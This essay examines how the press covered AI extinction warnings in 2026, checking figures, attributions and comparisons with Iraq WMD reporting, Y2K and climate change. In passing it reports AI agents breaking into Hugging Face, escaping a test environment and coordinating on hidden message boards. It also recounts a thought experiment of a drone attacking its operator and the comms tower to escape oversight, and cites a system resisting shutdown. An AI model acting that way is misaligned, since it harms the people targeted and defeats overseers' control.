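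Some prominent people have also changed their minds, which counts against the idea of a fixed sect. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Paul Christiano had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By September he was warning that "most people could die". But Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarises a discussion among MIT Technology Review writers, one of whom saw no realistic way for AI with present-day abilities to kill everyone. Another was more cautious, because some things people once dismissed as speculative have since happened.

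Advocates have a weaker case when they object to any mention of marketing. Dame Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", as both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hall was also "shocked" by the warnings. Readers need to know about the planned share sales, but a possible motive doesn't excuse reporters from examining the warnings themselves.

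### Scepticism as part of the job

Reporters who cover AI hear many large claims, and their weariness shows. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post", a tone advocates may dislike. But Forlini's main objection was that Coxon hadn't told people what to do, which suggests Forlini didn't consider the danger imaginary.

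Warzel would go further and have journalists concentrate on what AI can do now rather than on hypothetical futures. That rule would have allowed coverage of the Hugging Face break-in but excluded most of the extinction story, because even Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee behind the 10% estimate, said that current models pose a "low" risk. Hubinger worries about AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. If such a system is dangerous, reporting that waits until it exists will come too late to help anyone prevent it. Journalists already report election and hurricane forecasts, and they can report forecasts about AI if they make clear that they are forecasts.

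Some advocates accept sceptical articles as legitimate but complain that too many articles give no reasons. Some are rewritten company press releases, and others only express distaste for Silicon Valley. An article arguing in detail that AI progress is about to stall would help readers even if it turned out to be wrong.

Scripps News did give reasons in its explainer, so readers can tell what its sources disagree about. It notes that when Elon Musk promises to put people on Mars in five to seven years, reporters can ask whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander. For extinction, it asks the equivalent question of how software would get from hacking computers to making and spreading a virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing replies that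 making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing.

### The Air Force drone

In 2023 Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that an AI-controlled drone had turned on its human operator in a US Air Force simulation. The story came from a presentation that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave for Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society. According to dot.LA, a Los Angeles technology newsletter, the drone tried to kill the operator because it could complete its mission more easily without having to coordinate with him. After the rules were changed to deduct points for this, the newsletter said, the drone proposed destroying the communications tower that linked it to the operator.

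Vice and Insider first reported that the Air Force hadn't run such a simulation, and later confirmed that nobody had. Hamilton said the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, adding that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

Motherboard's source was a named officer with a relevant job, which is better sourcing than many AI stories have. But the claim was about an event, so asking the Air Force when it took place and who ran it would probably have exposed the mistake before publication.

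The thought experiment illustrates a real difficulty. If designers reward a system for hitting targets and then penalise one bad shortcut, the system may find another that they didn't think of. That is a reasonable argument to consider, but a test in which a drone behaved this way would have been much stronger evidence, and the report wrongly stated that this had happened.

dot.LA found a subtler error in USA Today, whose headline had President Biden warning that AI could "overtake human thinking". Biden had actually told Air Force graduates that some of the scientists he had met were very worried about this. The newsletter was too confident in the other direction, however. It saw no reason to suspect that AI would suddenly break free and decide to kill everyone. AI has killed nobody in this way, but OpenAI's agents did get out of a test environment three years later.

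### Reports of the Hugging Face break-in

METR and Redwood, the research groups that investigated the break-in, published their findings on 26 August. News reports differ on how many agents were involved. The Los Angeles Times explainer mentions 700 and Futrelle about 1,200. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, and linked 700 of the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, according to flyingpenguin's *LA Times Reports AI as Today’s Satanic Panic*, a blog post that checks a newspaper column against the published record. So 700 is the better figure for the attack itself.

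The column, by Anita Chabria of the Los Angeles Times, contained worse mistakes. It said an AI model had been using a secret message board left by earlier AI products "that knew they were doomed". This merged the message board in the Hugging Face investigation with a separate case, described in a report of 4 September, in which AI agents made 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki. According to flyingpenguin, neither report describes doomed models leaving knowledge to their successors.

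Chabria also wrote that more than 1,000 industry leaders had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. The July letter asked the government to support work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. According to flyingpenguin, the letter said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause or a slowdown yet, so someone could sign it and still want development to continue at full speed for now. The Los Angeles Times explainer made a similar mistake when it said the signatories had urged the government to coordinate a global slowdown.

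flyingpenguin is much less convincing when comparing the column to the satanic panic of the 1980s. In that case, an FBI specialist found no physical evidence of the organised cults that people feared. Here OpenAI has admitted the break-in and the victim is a known company. The blog also objects that the investigators used OpenAI's own model and $400,000 worth of its computing credits. Reporters should mention that, but the help doesn't seem to have bought a gentle report, since the findings made the incident look far more serious than OpenAI's first announcement had.

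Outlets also made smaller errors about Coxon, most of which made the warning sound more authoritative. Fortune ran an Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), under a headline about what Coxon "saw in 3 years of working at the lab". Coxon had spent those three years at two companies, and only four months of them at Anthropic. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave Coxon the wrong job title and overstated the role as leading pretraining efforts. Coxon helped to build the models and did not work in safety, and TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) correctly described three years of "pretraining research". Leong's headline did make the warning less urgent, because it gave the date as 2036, which fits Hubinger's forecast, while Coxon had spoken of the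 end of the decade.

### Rebutting a claim about sentience

Critics of the coverage also get facts wrong, often by answering a claim that the people giving the warnings don't make. dot.LA described artificial general intelligence as "the still far-off notion of truly conscious, sentient machines". The term normally refers to a system that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks, whether or not it is conscious. Bode made much the same mistake about Coxon and Hubinger in 2026.

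The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more sophisticated version of this argument in 2015, in a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes in a reply to the sceptic Michael Shermer. Pinker wrote that people who fear superintelligent robots project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a desire for power. But Pinker also defined intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal, and the warnings require little more than that. The danger they describe comes from the means a system might use to reach a goal that people gave it.

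Several news organisations explained this well. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* said that people who worry about extinction don't usually expect robots like those in the *Terminator* films, which set out to exterminate humans. Business Today gave the example of a system that tries to stop people from switching it off because it couldn't complete its task if they did. Such a system wouldn't need to fear death or feel anything.

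Journalists are partly responsible for the confusion when they write that AI models "knew they were doomed". Futrelle was more careful when he described the agents' messages as excited, because he then reminded readers that agents aren't living beings and can't feel excitement.

Sceptics have better arguments. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times explainer say that even a very capable AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. Larsen and Xing argued over a version of this point without needing to discuss whether a machine can be conscious.

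### Who gave the 10% estimate?

Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Wired correctly credited the statement to "a senior Anthropic leader", in a passage that Science and Culture reproduces. tbreak, a technology site, gave Hubinger's name, job and time frame, and told readers that The Verge had checked the original posts.

ABC and CBS attributed the estimate to a researcher who had resigned. In South Korea, the headline of Financial News' *More Than a 10% Chance Humanity Will Be Extinct Within 10 Years* (2026) also did so, attributing it to the "Anthropic Researcher Who Worked at OpenAI". CBS had named the right person on 9 September, more than two weeks before its mistake.

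Attributing the warning to a researcher who had quit misleads people on both sides of the argument. Those inclined to believe the warning would want to know that it came from a person whose job is to study the problem, and those who suspect marketing would want to know that this person still works for a company about to sell shares.

### How to report a personal estimate

A percentage means little until readers know what it is a percentage of. Three figures that have appeared in the news look comparable but describe different things:

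| | Hubinger, 2026 | Dario Amodei, 2025 | Survey of AI experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Over 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | Things go "really, really badly" | Extinction or "severe disempowerment" |
| Period | The next decade | None reported | None reported |
| Whose view | One safety researcher | One chief executive | The median respondent |
| Source | CBS News | Hindustan Times | The Week |

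Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going very badly, which could include disasters that most people would survive. Howard Kurtz probably had this figure in mind when he joked about a 3 in 4 chance of survival. If so, he presented it as the chance of everybody dying.

Wording can also blur the outcome. CBS's headline gave a "more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'", which literally means the probability that such an outcome is possible. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI *will* kill everyone, and a reporter can say so plainly or ask what he meant.

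Readers also need to know where the number comes from. Axios wrote that leading researchers routinely "calculate" the risk of extinction, which suggests a formula and data. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and gave reasons that a reporter could summarise in a sentence: AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and, in the words of the post Axios quoted, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Readers can examine and dispute those reasons, even though nobody can derive 10% from them.

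Jay Richards, quoted in Science and Culture, advises people not to take seriously anyone who claims to be able to calculate the probability of extinction. His advice is fair when someone claims to have calculated it, but too harsh on someone who offers a personal judgement and labels it as one, as a doctor might when a disease is too rare for reliable statistics. The doctor has seen similar patients, though, and nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, so an honest report would also include the caveat that the number rests on very little experience.

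Finally, a story that quotes one estimate should include others for comparison. Experts' figures vary so widely that a producer can make the news frightening or soothing just by choosing whom to quote. A survey's median avoids that problem, but it can hide how far apart the answers were.

A news presenter could say all of this in about 25 seconds: "Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. That is a personal judgement about future systems, not a calculation, and Hubinger considers the risk from today's AI low. Other experts' estimates range from far below 1% to well over 50%."

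## Is the comparison with reporting on Iraq before the 2003 war sound?

Bernice Harvey's column in The Blaze likened the New York Times's reporting on AI to its treatment of Iraq's alleged weapons, but did not develop the comparison. It deserves a closer look. In 2002 and early 2003, leading American news organisations reported a grave threat largely on the word of insiders whose evidence outsiders couldn't see, and the threat turned out not to exist. Reporters who cover AI companies also depend on insiders with secrets. (As evidence of left-wing bias, though, Iraq is an odd choice, since the Times's mistakes helped a Republican president.)

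### How the press got Iraq wrong

President George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological or chemical weapons) and might pass them to terrorists. Iraq had made and used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the claim was not absurd. But in August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq now had such weapons. Wyatt Andrews, who covered the administration for CBS, recalls in Poynter's *When the press amplified false claims about Iraq* (2025) that reporters knew some lower-level analysts doubted the intelligence. Andrews says reporters asked about this but did not press hard enough.

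On 8 September 2002 the Times reported that Iraq had tried to obtain aluminium tubes, allegedly for machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The article, by Judith Miller and Michael Gordon, relied heavily on administration officials. Cheney cited it that same day on NBC's *Meet the Press*. According to PBS's 2004 broadcast *The New York Times WMD Coverage*, he said he didn't want to discuss specific intelligence sources, but that the matter was now public. Most weapons experts disputed the claim about the tubes.

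Officials held the secret evidence and chose which parts to release. The Times printed what they released, and the vice president then cited the Times. Viewers could easily have thought that the White House and the newspaper had reached the same conclusion independently, when most of the information came from the same source. Officials also cited the defection of Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, as proof of Iraqi deceit, but left out his statement, reported by Newsweek before the war, that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons (Common Dreams, 2013).

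In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that "solid sources" supported every statement in his speech on Iraq's weapons. The invasion began the next month. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for the weapons, told Congress, "We were almost all wrong."

The Times's reporters had some grounds for concern. David Albright, a weapons analyst, doubted the official account of the tubes. But he also published a paper that month about a possible secret nuclear effort at another Iraqi site, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books defending the article on the tubes. A reader could reject the evidence about the tubes and still reasonably worry about Iraq.

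### The Maryland study

The best-known study of the reporting is *Media Coverage of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) by Susan Moeller, a journalism professor at the University of Maryland. It compared coverage in three periods of about three weeks, in May 1998, October 2002 and May 2003. The first included India's nuclear tests. The second began the day after Congress approved military action against Iraq, and the third began on the day Bush declared major combat over.

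Moeller's study covered eleven outlets. Four were American newspapers (the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Christian Science Monitor) and two were British newspapers (The Guardian and The Daily Telegraph). The others were Newsweek, US News & World Report, The Economist and two NPR news programmes. The table shows how many articles mentioned weapons of mass destruction in connection with each country, with the number on the front page in brackets.

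| Period | Iraq | North Korea | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–26 May 1998 | 7 (1) | 3 (0) | 214 (35) |
| 11–31 October 2002 | 270 (50) | 135 (20) | 11 (0) |
| 1–21 May 2003 | 212 (27) | 58 (8) | 19 (2) |

Much of the change reflects events, since India's tests were news in 1998. But North Korea admitted to a secret nuclear programme in October 2002, and coverage of it had fallen by more than half by the following May, although the crisis had become more serious. Moeller found that the press generally gave a weapons story about as much importance as the White House did.

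Journalists also adopted the administration's language. They wrote about weapons of mass destruction as one "monolithic menace", although a nuclear bomb is far more destructive than a chemical shell, and they often blurred the difference between having a weapons programme and having weapons. In 1998 most had carefully separated terrorism from the spread of such weapons, but by October 2002 they were repeating Bush's claim that the two were linked. Few news stories expressed reservations about the evidence.

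Moeller blames journalistic habit more than political bias. A conventional news report begins with what the most important person said and leaves objections for later. In October 2002, for example, a front-page Times article noted only in its last paragraph, on an inside page, that Bush had linked Saddam to the terrorist group al-Qaeda "without citing evidence". Such a report can leave a false impression even if every sentence in it is accurate.

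British journalists were more critical than American ones, partly because senior British politicians openly opposed some of their government's policies, which gave reporters someone to quote. Most leading Democrats in the United States had supported the president or kept quiet.

Moeller's study leaves out November 2002 to April 2003, a period that includes Powell's speech and the invasion. It also does not cover television. Other evidence covers both gaps.

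### Doubts on the inside pages

On 26 May 2004 the Times published an editors' note admitting that its coverage "was not as rigorous as it should have been". The editors wrote that alarming articles about Iraq had tended to appear prominently, while later articles questioning them were sometimes buried or never written. The note itself ran at the bottom of page A10, The New York Review of Books observed. PBS counted 16 suspect stories, and Miller had written or co-written ten of them. According to another article in The New York Review of Books, Miller had told a colleague that Ahmed Chalabi, an Iraqi exile who wanted to overthrow Saddam, had provided "most of the front page exclusives" on the weapons.

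Tom Rosenstiel, who ran a journalism research group, told PBS that Times reporters had often checked a claim with people friendly with its original source. He called this a "closed circle". If an official and an exile both say that Iraq is hiding weapons, but the official heard it from the exile, a reporter who quotes both still has only one source.

Walter Pincus, a reporter at The Washington Post, doubted the evidence, but his editors gave his doubts little prominence. On 7 February 2003, two days after Powell's speech, he reported that foreign officials, terrorism experts and members of Congress disputed the link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The Nation's *The Postwar Post* notes that the article ran on page A21 and that a similar one a week later ran on A20. On 16 March, days before the invasion, he reported on page A17 that intelligence agencies lacked specific information about the banned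 weapons.

Kurtz (2004), in *The Post on WMDs*, wrote that even this placement took the help of Bob Woodward, the paper's most famous reporter. Howard Kurtz was then the Post's media critic and now criticises AI coverage for Fox News. He counted more than 140 front-page Post stories repeating the administration's case for war between August 2002 and the invasion. Woodward told him the paper should have warned readers that the case was "shakier" than many people believed, the Associated Press reported. The Post also killed a story by its Pentagon correspondent, Thomas Ricks, the journalist Michael Massing said on Democracy Now!.

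One defender of the Post pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the section containing Pincus's last article also had much tough reporting on the risks of war. Two of those stories began on the front page. But they were about whether the war would go well, and neither mentioned that anyone doubted the reason for it. According to Common Dreams, even Pincus's article did not mention that anyone thought the weapons might not exist.

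Reporters at Knight Ridder, a chain of regional newspapers, did better. According to Transcend's *Iraq and the Media*, Warren Strobel and Jonathan Landay reported on 6 September 2002, two days before the Times's story about the tubes, that senior officials were worried about a lack of hard evidence. Their editor, John Walcott, later explained that the political appointees had "closed ranks", so reporters had to talk to less senior people. *Now They Tell Us* (2004), a blog post on Massing's work, quotes Walcott's advice to cultivate "less glamorous people in the bowels of the bureaucracy". The chain had no paper in Washington or New York. In the Columbia Journalism Review's view, this is why most prominent reporters in the capital either didn't read its stories or didn't follow them up.

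In a Nieman Reports article, Moeller named Strobel, Landay and Walcott among the reporters who had stayed sceptical. Another was Dana Milbank of the Post. His front-page article of 22 October 2002 checked three of Bush's statements, which he could do without seeing secret files. Bush had warned that Iraqi drones could target the United States, but they lacked the range. He had cited an international report that Iraq was six months from a nuclear weapon, but no such report existed. The third statement concerned a labour dispute that had ended long before.

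### Who spoke on television

In *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), the political scientists Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino examined all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. They report that Bush administration officials were quoted most often, that anti-war groups and opposition Democrats were "barely audible", and that coverage on the whole favoured war. But the networks often reported opposition from abroad.

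An earlier draft shows why counting opinions isn't enough to judge whether coverage was balanced. It covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS, according to Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008). CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI* reports that 34% of the quotes supported the administration, 35% were neutral and 30% opposed it. However, Saddam and his officials supplied 40% of the opposing quotes, other foreign sources 17% and United Nations officials 8%.

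Hayes and Guardino argue in *Influence from Abroad* that foreign criticism helped turn many Democrats and independents against the invasion when their own leaders said little. The National Interest's *Foreign Influence in the News?* reports their estimate that the criticism lowered support for military action by about nine percentage points.

Two campaigning groups also analysed the coverage and reached opposite verdicts. *In Iraq Crisis, Networks Are Megaphones for Official Views*, by the left-leaning watchdog FAIR, looked at 393 people who appeared in nightly news stories in the two weeks around Powell's speech and found that 17% were sceptical. *Peter's Peace Platoon*, by the conservative Media Research Center, reviewed 234 ABC stories from early 2003 and complained that the network was too harsh on the administration and too easy on its opponents, including Iraq. It considered CBS and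 NBC more balanced. With hindsight, reporters were too gentle with the administration's claims about weapons, so ABC's harshness on that subject looks justified. In September 2026 the Media Research Center accused ABC of alarmism about AI and again preferred CBS. It may be right this time, but the Iraq case shows that less critical coverage isn't always more accurate.

### Iraq and AI compared

| Feature | Iraq, 2002–2003 | Advanced AI, September 2026 |
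|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warnings | Senior officials and Iraqi exiles | AI company staff and executives, academics, campaigners |
| What they could gain | Support for removing Saddam | Investment, favourable rules, influence or funding |
| What outsiders could inspect | Sites that UN inspectors visited, but not most intelligence | The break-ins, but not most unreleased models |
| Where doubts appeared | Mostly on inside pages or from foreign leaders | In news reports, opinion columns and broadcasts, and from the president |
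| What the White House wanted | To convince people of the threat | To play it down |
| What action people urged | Invasion | Mostly regulation or slower development, though some wanted a ban |
| What the central claim was about | Weapons that supposedly already existed | Systems that nobody has yet built |

The main similarity is that insiders with a stake in the matter describe evidence that outsiders cannot see. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, reporters had to rely largely on the company to describe how dangerous it was. Until an outside review partly confirmed that account in June, a careful report on Mythos, like one on Iraq's aluminum tubes, would have said who was making the claim, what they might gain, and that no outsider had confirmed it.

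The September coverage also had something like Rosenstiel's closed circle. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks quickly backed Jacob Coxon's warning, but all three had worked at the same company. Their support is good evidence that Coxon had described colleagues' fears accurately, though much weaker evidence that those fears are justified, because people who work together hear the same arguments and see the same test results. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are more independent, but they too are making predictions.

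Reporters can also blur different AI dangers together, as they blurred different weapons before the Iraq war. A story repeats this mistake if it moves from a misbehaving chatbot to a hacked website to human extinction and calls them all "AI risk". Today's agents can break into a company's servers, but that doesn't mean they can kill everyone, just as a country with a weapons programme doesn't necessarily have a weapon.

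Moeller's criticism of numbers applies to AI forecasts too. In May 2003, newspapers described a proposed American bunker-busting bomb as six, ten or up to 70 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The last two figures appeared in the Washington Post on consecutive days. None of the stories explained what the extra power would do, such as how many people it might kill. A 10% chance of "doom" can likewise sound precise while leaving readers unsure what "doom" means.

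### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is the president's position. In 2002 the White House spread the alarm and reporters followed its lead. In September 2026 Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax and broadcasters led with them anyway, so deference to the White House doesn't explain their coverage. Patriotism also discouraged doubt in 2002, because reporters feared that hard questions would make them look disloyal. In 2026 the patriotic argument, that America must beat China, was mostly used against the warnings.

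Sceptics had no trouble getting published either. Fox News, The Intercept and the Los Angeles Times all ran attacks on the extinction story within weeks, and several news reports quoted specialists who thought it far-fetched. Politicians disagreed openly, which gave reporters the kind of domestic dispute that was missing before the Iraq war. But the television study suggests also checking whether the sceptics were credible, since a fair broadcast needs credible sceptics as well as enough of them. When ABC set Trump against three AI executives, viewers who distrusted the president might have dismissed doubts that they would have taken seriously from a computer scientist.

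Some of the evidence about AI is also public, including the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face break-in. Officials' selective disclosures before the Iraq war exaggerated the threat, whereas OpenAI's first announcement understated the break-in.

Following Walcott's advice would also produce a different result in 2026. Before the Iraq war, reporters who talked to less senior people found more doubt than leaders expressed in public. Reporters who did the same at AI companies would find plenty of alarm, as Coxon's account and July's petition suggest, so this isn't a case of frightened leaders overruling calm experts. Staff may still be wrong, especially if companies like Anthropic attract people who were already worried.

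Another way to judge insiders is to compare what they say with what they do. John Steinbruner, who directed the centre that published Moeller's study, argued in the study's foreword that it would have been extremely irresponsible to invade Iraq while believing that Iraq could retaliate with hidden weapons of enormous power. He inferred that American commanders did not believe it could. Reporters could have asked about this before the war. The same comparison is less conclusive for AI, because companies that keep building a technology they call deadly may not believe their own warnings, or may believe that a less careful rival would build it if they stopped.

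### Deference can also hide a danger

The earliest period Moeller studied suggests that the press can also understate threats, though the Iraq case is usually told as a story about exaggeration. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton responded fairly calmly to India's nuclear tests, and so did the press. Newsweek told readers that if they really wanted to worry, they should think about poorly guarded Russian weapons. Few journalists suggested that India's or Pakistan's nuclear programme might help terrorists. After revelations that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad, Moeller wrote in Nieman Reports that perhaps journalists should have.

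Official estimates of Iraq's weapons had once been too low. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was further along than American intelligence had believed.

So reporters would be wrong to conclude from Iraq that they should distrust every frightening claim. Trump and David Sacks were also making claims in 2026, and reporters should ask them for evidence that the danger is small, just as they should ask Anthropic for evidence that it is large.

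### What a mistake would cost

The invasion of Iraq led to the deaths of more than 4,700 American and allied troops and over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, according to figures that Poynter cites. No government could undo the invasion after searches failed to find the alleged weapons. Most of what AI safety advocates want is easier to reverse. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement or end a pause, though by then patients might have died waiting for a drug that faster AI progress would have delivered, and a rival country might have taken the lead. A worldwide ban enforced by military threats would carry a greater risk of irreversible harm like that in Iraq.

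If the warnings about AI are right and governments ignore them, the harm could be far greater than that of the Iraq war. This is a good reason to investigate the warnings, but not a reason to believe them. Bush argued similarly in October 2002 that the risk of Saddam using weapons of mass destruction or giving them to terrorists was "simply too great". The harm he described would have been terrible, but the public needed to know how likely it was, and more vivid descriptions could not establish that. Moeller therefore advised journalists to debate worst-case reasoning instead of just repeating it.

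### What the analogy can prove

The Iraq coverage shows that respected reporters can be badly wrong when they rely on sources who have a stake in the story and cite secret evidence. That is a reason to put less trust in a claim that rests only on an AI company's word, but it is not evidence about what AI systems can do. If American troops had found a large stock of chemical weapons in April 2003, Bush would have been right about the weapons, but the Times's story about the tubes would have been just as poorly sourced. Careless reporting about AI could likewise describe a real danger.

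Investigators proved the Iraq claims false by searching the country. Pointing to earlier cases in which governments had misled the press had not been enough to do so. AI's critics can also check claims about the present, for instance by testing a model or reading the records of a break-in, but nobody can yet run such checks on a system that doesn't exist.

Several of Moeller's recommendations apply directly to AI. Journalists should tell readers when they can't confirm a claim, look for a reason when officials suddenly sound more alarmed, and be suspicious of both the timing and the content of disclosures. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, a reporter following this advice would have asked what Anthropic had learned since the spring and mentioned its upcoming share sale. Any new test results would have strengthened the story, and a lack of them would also have been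 worth reporting.

The Times's editors could write their note in 2004 because by then the search for weapons had failed. Editors may never be able to correct the record on AI as clearly. Hubinger's forecast runs until 2036, and humanity's survival to that date won't show that a 10% chance was too high, since he thought survival was much more likely.

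## Do Y2K, climate change or early Covid make better comparisons?

Besides Iraq, people arguing about AI coverage have cited three precedents: the fear that computers would misread the year 2000 (Y2K), climate change, and the first weeks of Covid. On the conservative site Hot Air, *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) used all three to dismiss the September warnings. A companion piece published the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), conceded that AI could still cause cyberattacks and economic damage. After an earlier burst of alarm, Briggs complained in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy* that it was "like Y2K was infected by covid". But other writers have used each of these episodes to argue that people should worry more about AI.

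### Y2K

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. In 1999, a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 and get 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Some systems would crash, while others would keep running but produce wrong bills or reject valid insurance claims. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, dates the first published warning to 1971, though the public took little notice until the late 1990s. *The Y2K problem* puts the cost of repairs at between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide.

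Very little went wrong on the night itself, so Y2K has become a favourite example of a false alarm. Fox News ran a column called "AI hysteria has a Y2K problem". PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) recalls a pastor who told the congregation to stockpile food, and a sceptical author who bought one can of green beans. On the left, Willies (2026) accepts in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* that the bug was real but thinks fear of it set off a spending frenzy, which corporations are now repeating with AI. The conservative columnist Peggy Noonan draws the opposite lesson in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, arguing that computers have been causing the expected havoc slowly ever since.

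We would expect a quiet New Year whether the Y2K bug was harmless or was serious but fixed in time. Suppose someone in December 1999 thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. A quiet night is certain if the bug is harmless, and might be 90% likely if it is serious but fixed. A quiet night should then raise this person's estimate of the chance that the bug was a false alarm from 50% to only about 53%.

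The faulty programs provide better evidence. An engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and see whether it still worked. In *Y2K* (2026), a former programmer at British Columbia's health ministry recalls that part of its claims system plainly had the fault in about 1983. Managers ignored it then, but the ministry later brought in skilled contractors who fixed its systems before the deadline. That is one person's memory, but uncaught faults did harm elsewhere. In Sheffield, a Y2K fault in a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

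The best evidence for the sceptics is that countries such as Italy and Russia, which did much less to prepare for Y2K, also had few serious failures. This is partly because some of them relied less on computers, and latecomers could use fixes that others had already paid for. But the lack of failures also suggests that some of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Although the bug was real, the more lurid predictions about it were wrong.

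TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past* points out that a threat people have dealt with can look exaggerated afterwards. That is also a convenient point for its author, who works in cybersecurity at an IT services company. Anyone could defend a failed prediction this way, so whoever does needs to show what people did to prevent the harm. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2036, records of dangerous faults that companies found and fixed would be much better evidence that people prevented one than the lack of a catastrophe would be.

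President Bill Clinton said in 1998 that an unrepaired Y2K bug might cause just "a rash of annoyances" but could also affect electric power, and that people could fix it in time. By Loeb's account, the most outlandish claims got more attention. But engineers knew how to fix the bug, so reporters in 1999 could ask a bank or a power company how much of the work it had finished. Reporters covering AI can't check progress this way, because there is no agreed method for making superintelligent AI safe.

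### Climate change

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* accuses the media and liberal politicians of reusing a "climate template", in which they predict a catastrophe by some date, demand sweeping government control, and choose a new date when the old one passes. The article's best example of someone who has warned about both climate and AI is the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and cited the world's failure to heed early warnings about the climate. But Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, describes two almost completely separate groups, with climate alarm associated with the centre-left and AI alarm with right-wing libertarians. A few people like McKibben who belong to both groups are not enough to show that they are one movement.

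The Dossier also complains that the AI prophecy is unfalsifiable, because its believers can say either that the disaster proved them right or that they prevented it just in time. Y2K raised the same problem, and AI safety advocates should take it seriously. However, nearly all the article's evidence is about jobs, such as the Yale Budget Lab's finding of no major disruption across the economy. That is a good reply to Bernie Sanders's forecasts of mass unemployment, but not to fears of losing control of AI. The article also calls the jobs forecast testable right now, which is hard to reconcile with calling the prophecy unfalsifiable.

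The journalist Robinson Meyer, in the climate publication Heatmap, used climate change to make the opposite case, comparing AI companies to Exxon. Robson's *Artificial insinuations* attacks the essay but quotes enough of it to show the argument. Exxon's scientists concluded around 1980 that fossil fuels could have catastrophic effects, and its executives later chose to cast doubt on the science. AI executives have mostly acknowledged the risks of their technology. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic warned in a leaked draft of its share prospectus that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The comparison fits better if Jacob Coxon is right that executives admit to more fear in private than in public.

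Some climate advocates worry that AI is taking attention from their cause. Harlan, in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, cites Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who points out that climate change is already killing people. The same article quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, who thinks AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity. Both can be right, because climate change can be killing people now and still be less likely to cause human extinction.

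*Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, the best-known study of false balance, examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. Another 35% included both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% stressed doubts about it.

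The Boykoffs could describe the even split as bias because they could compare it with the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for the world's governments. Scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing to global warming.

AI risk has no equivalent benchmark. The Irish Times contrasts the superforecasters' very low estimate of extinction by 2100 with a 2023 exercise in which nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her book that such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Giving equal time to people who believe in the extinction risk and people who doubt it is therefore not enough to show that a story has false balance.

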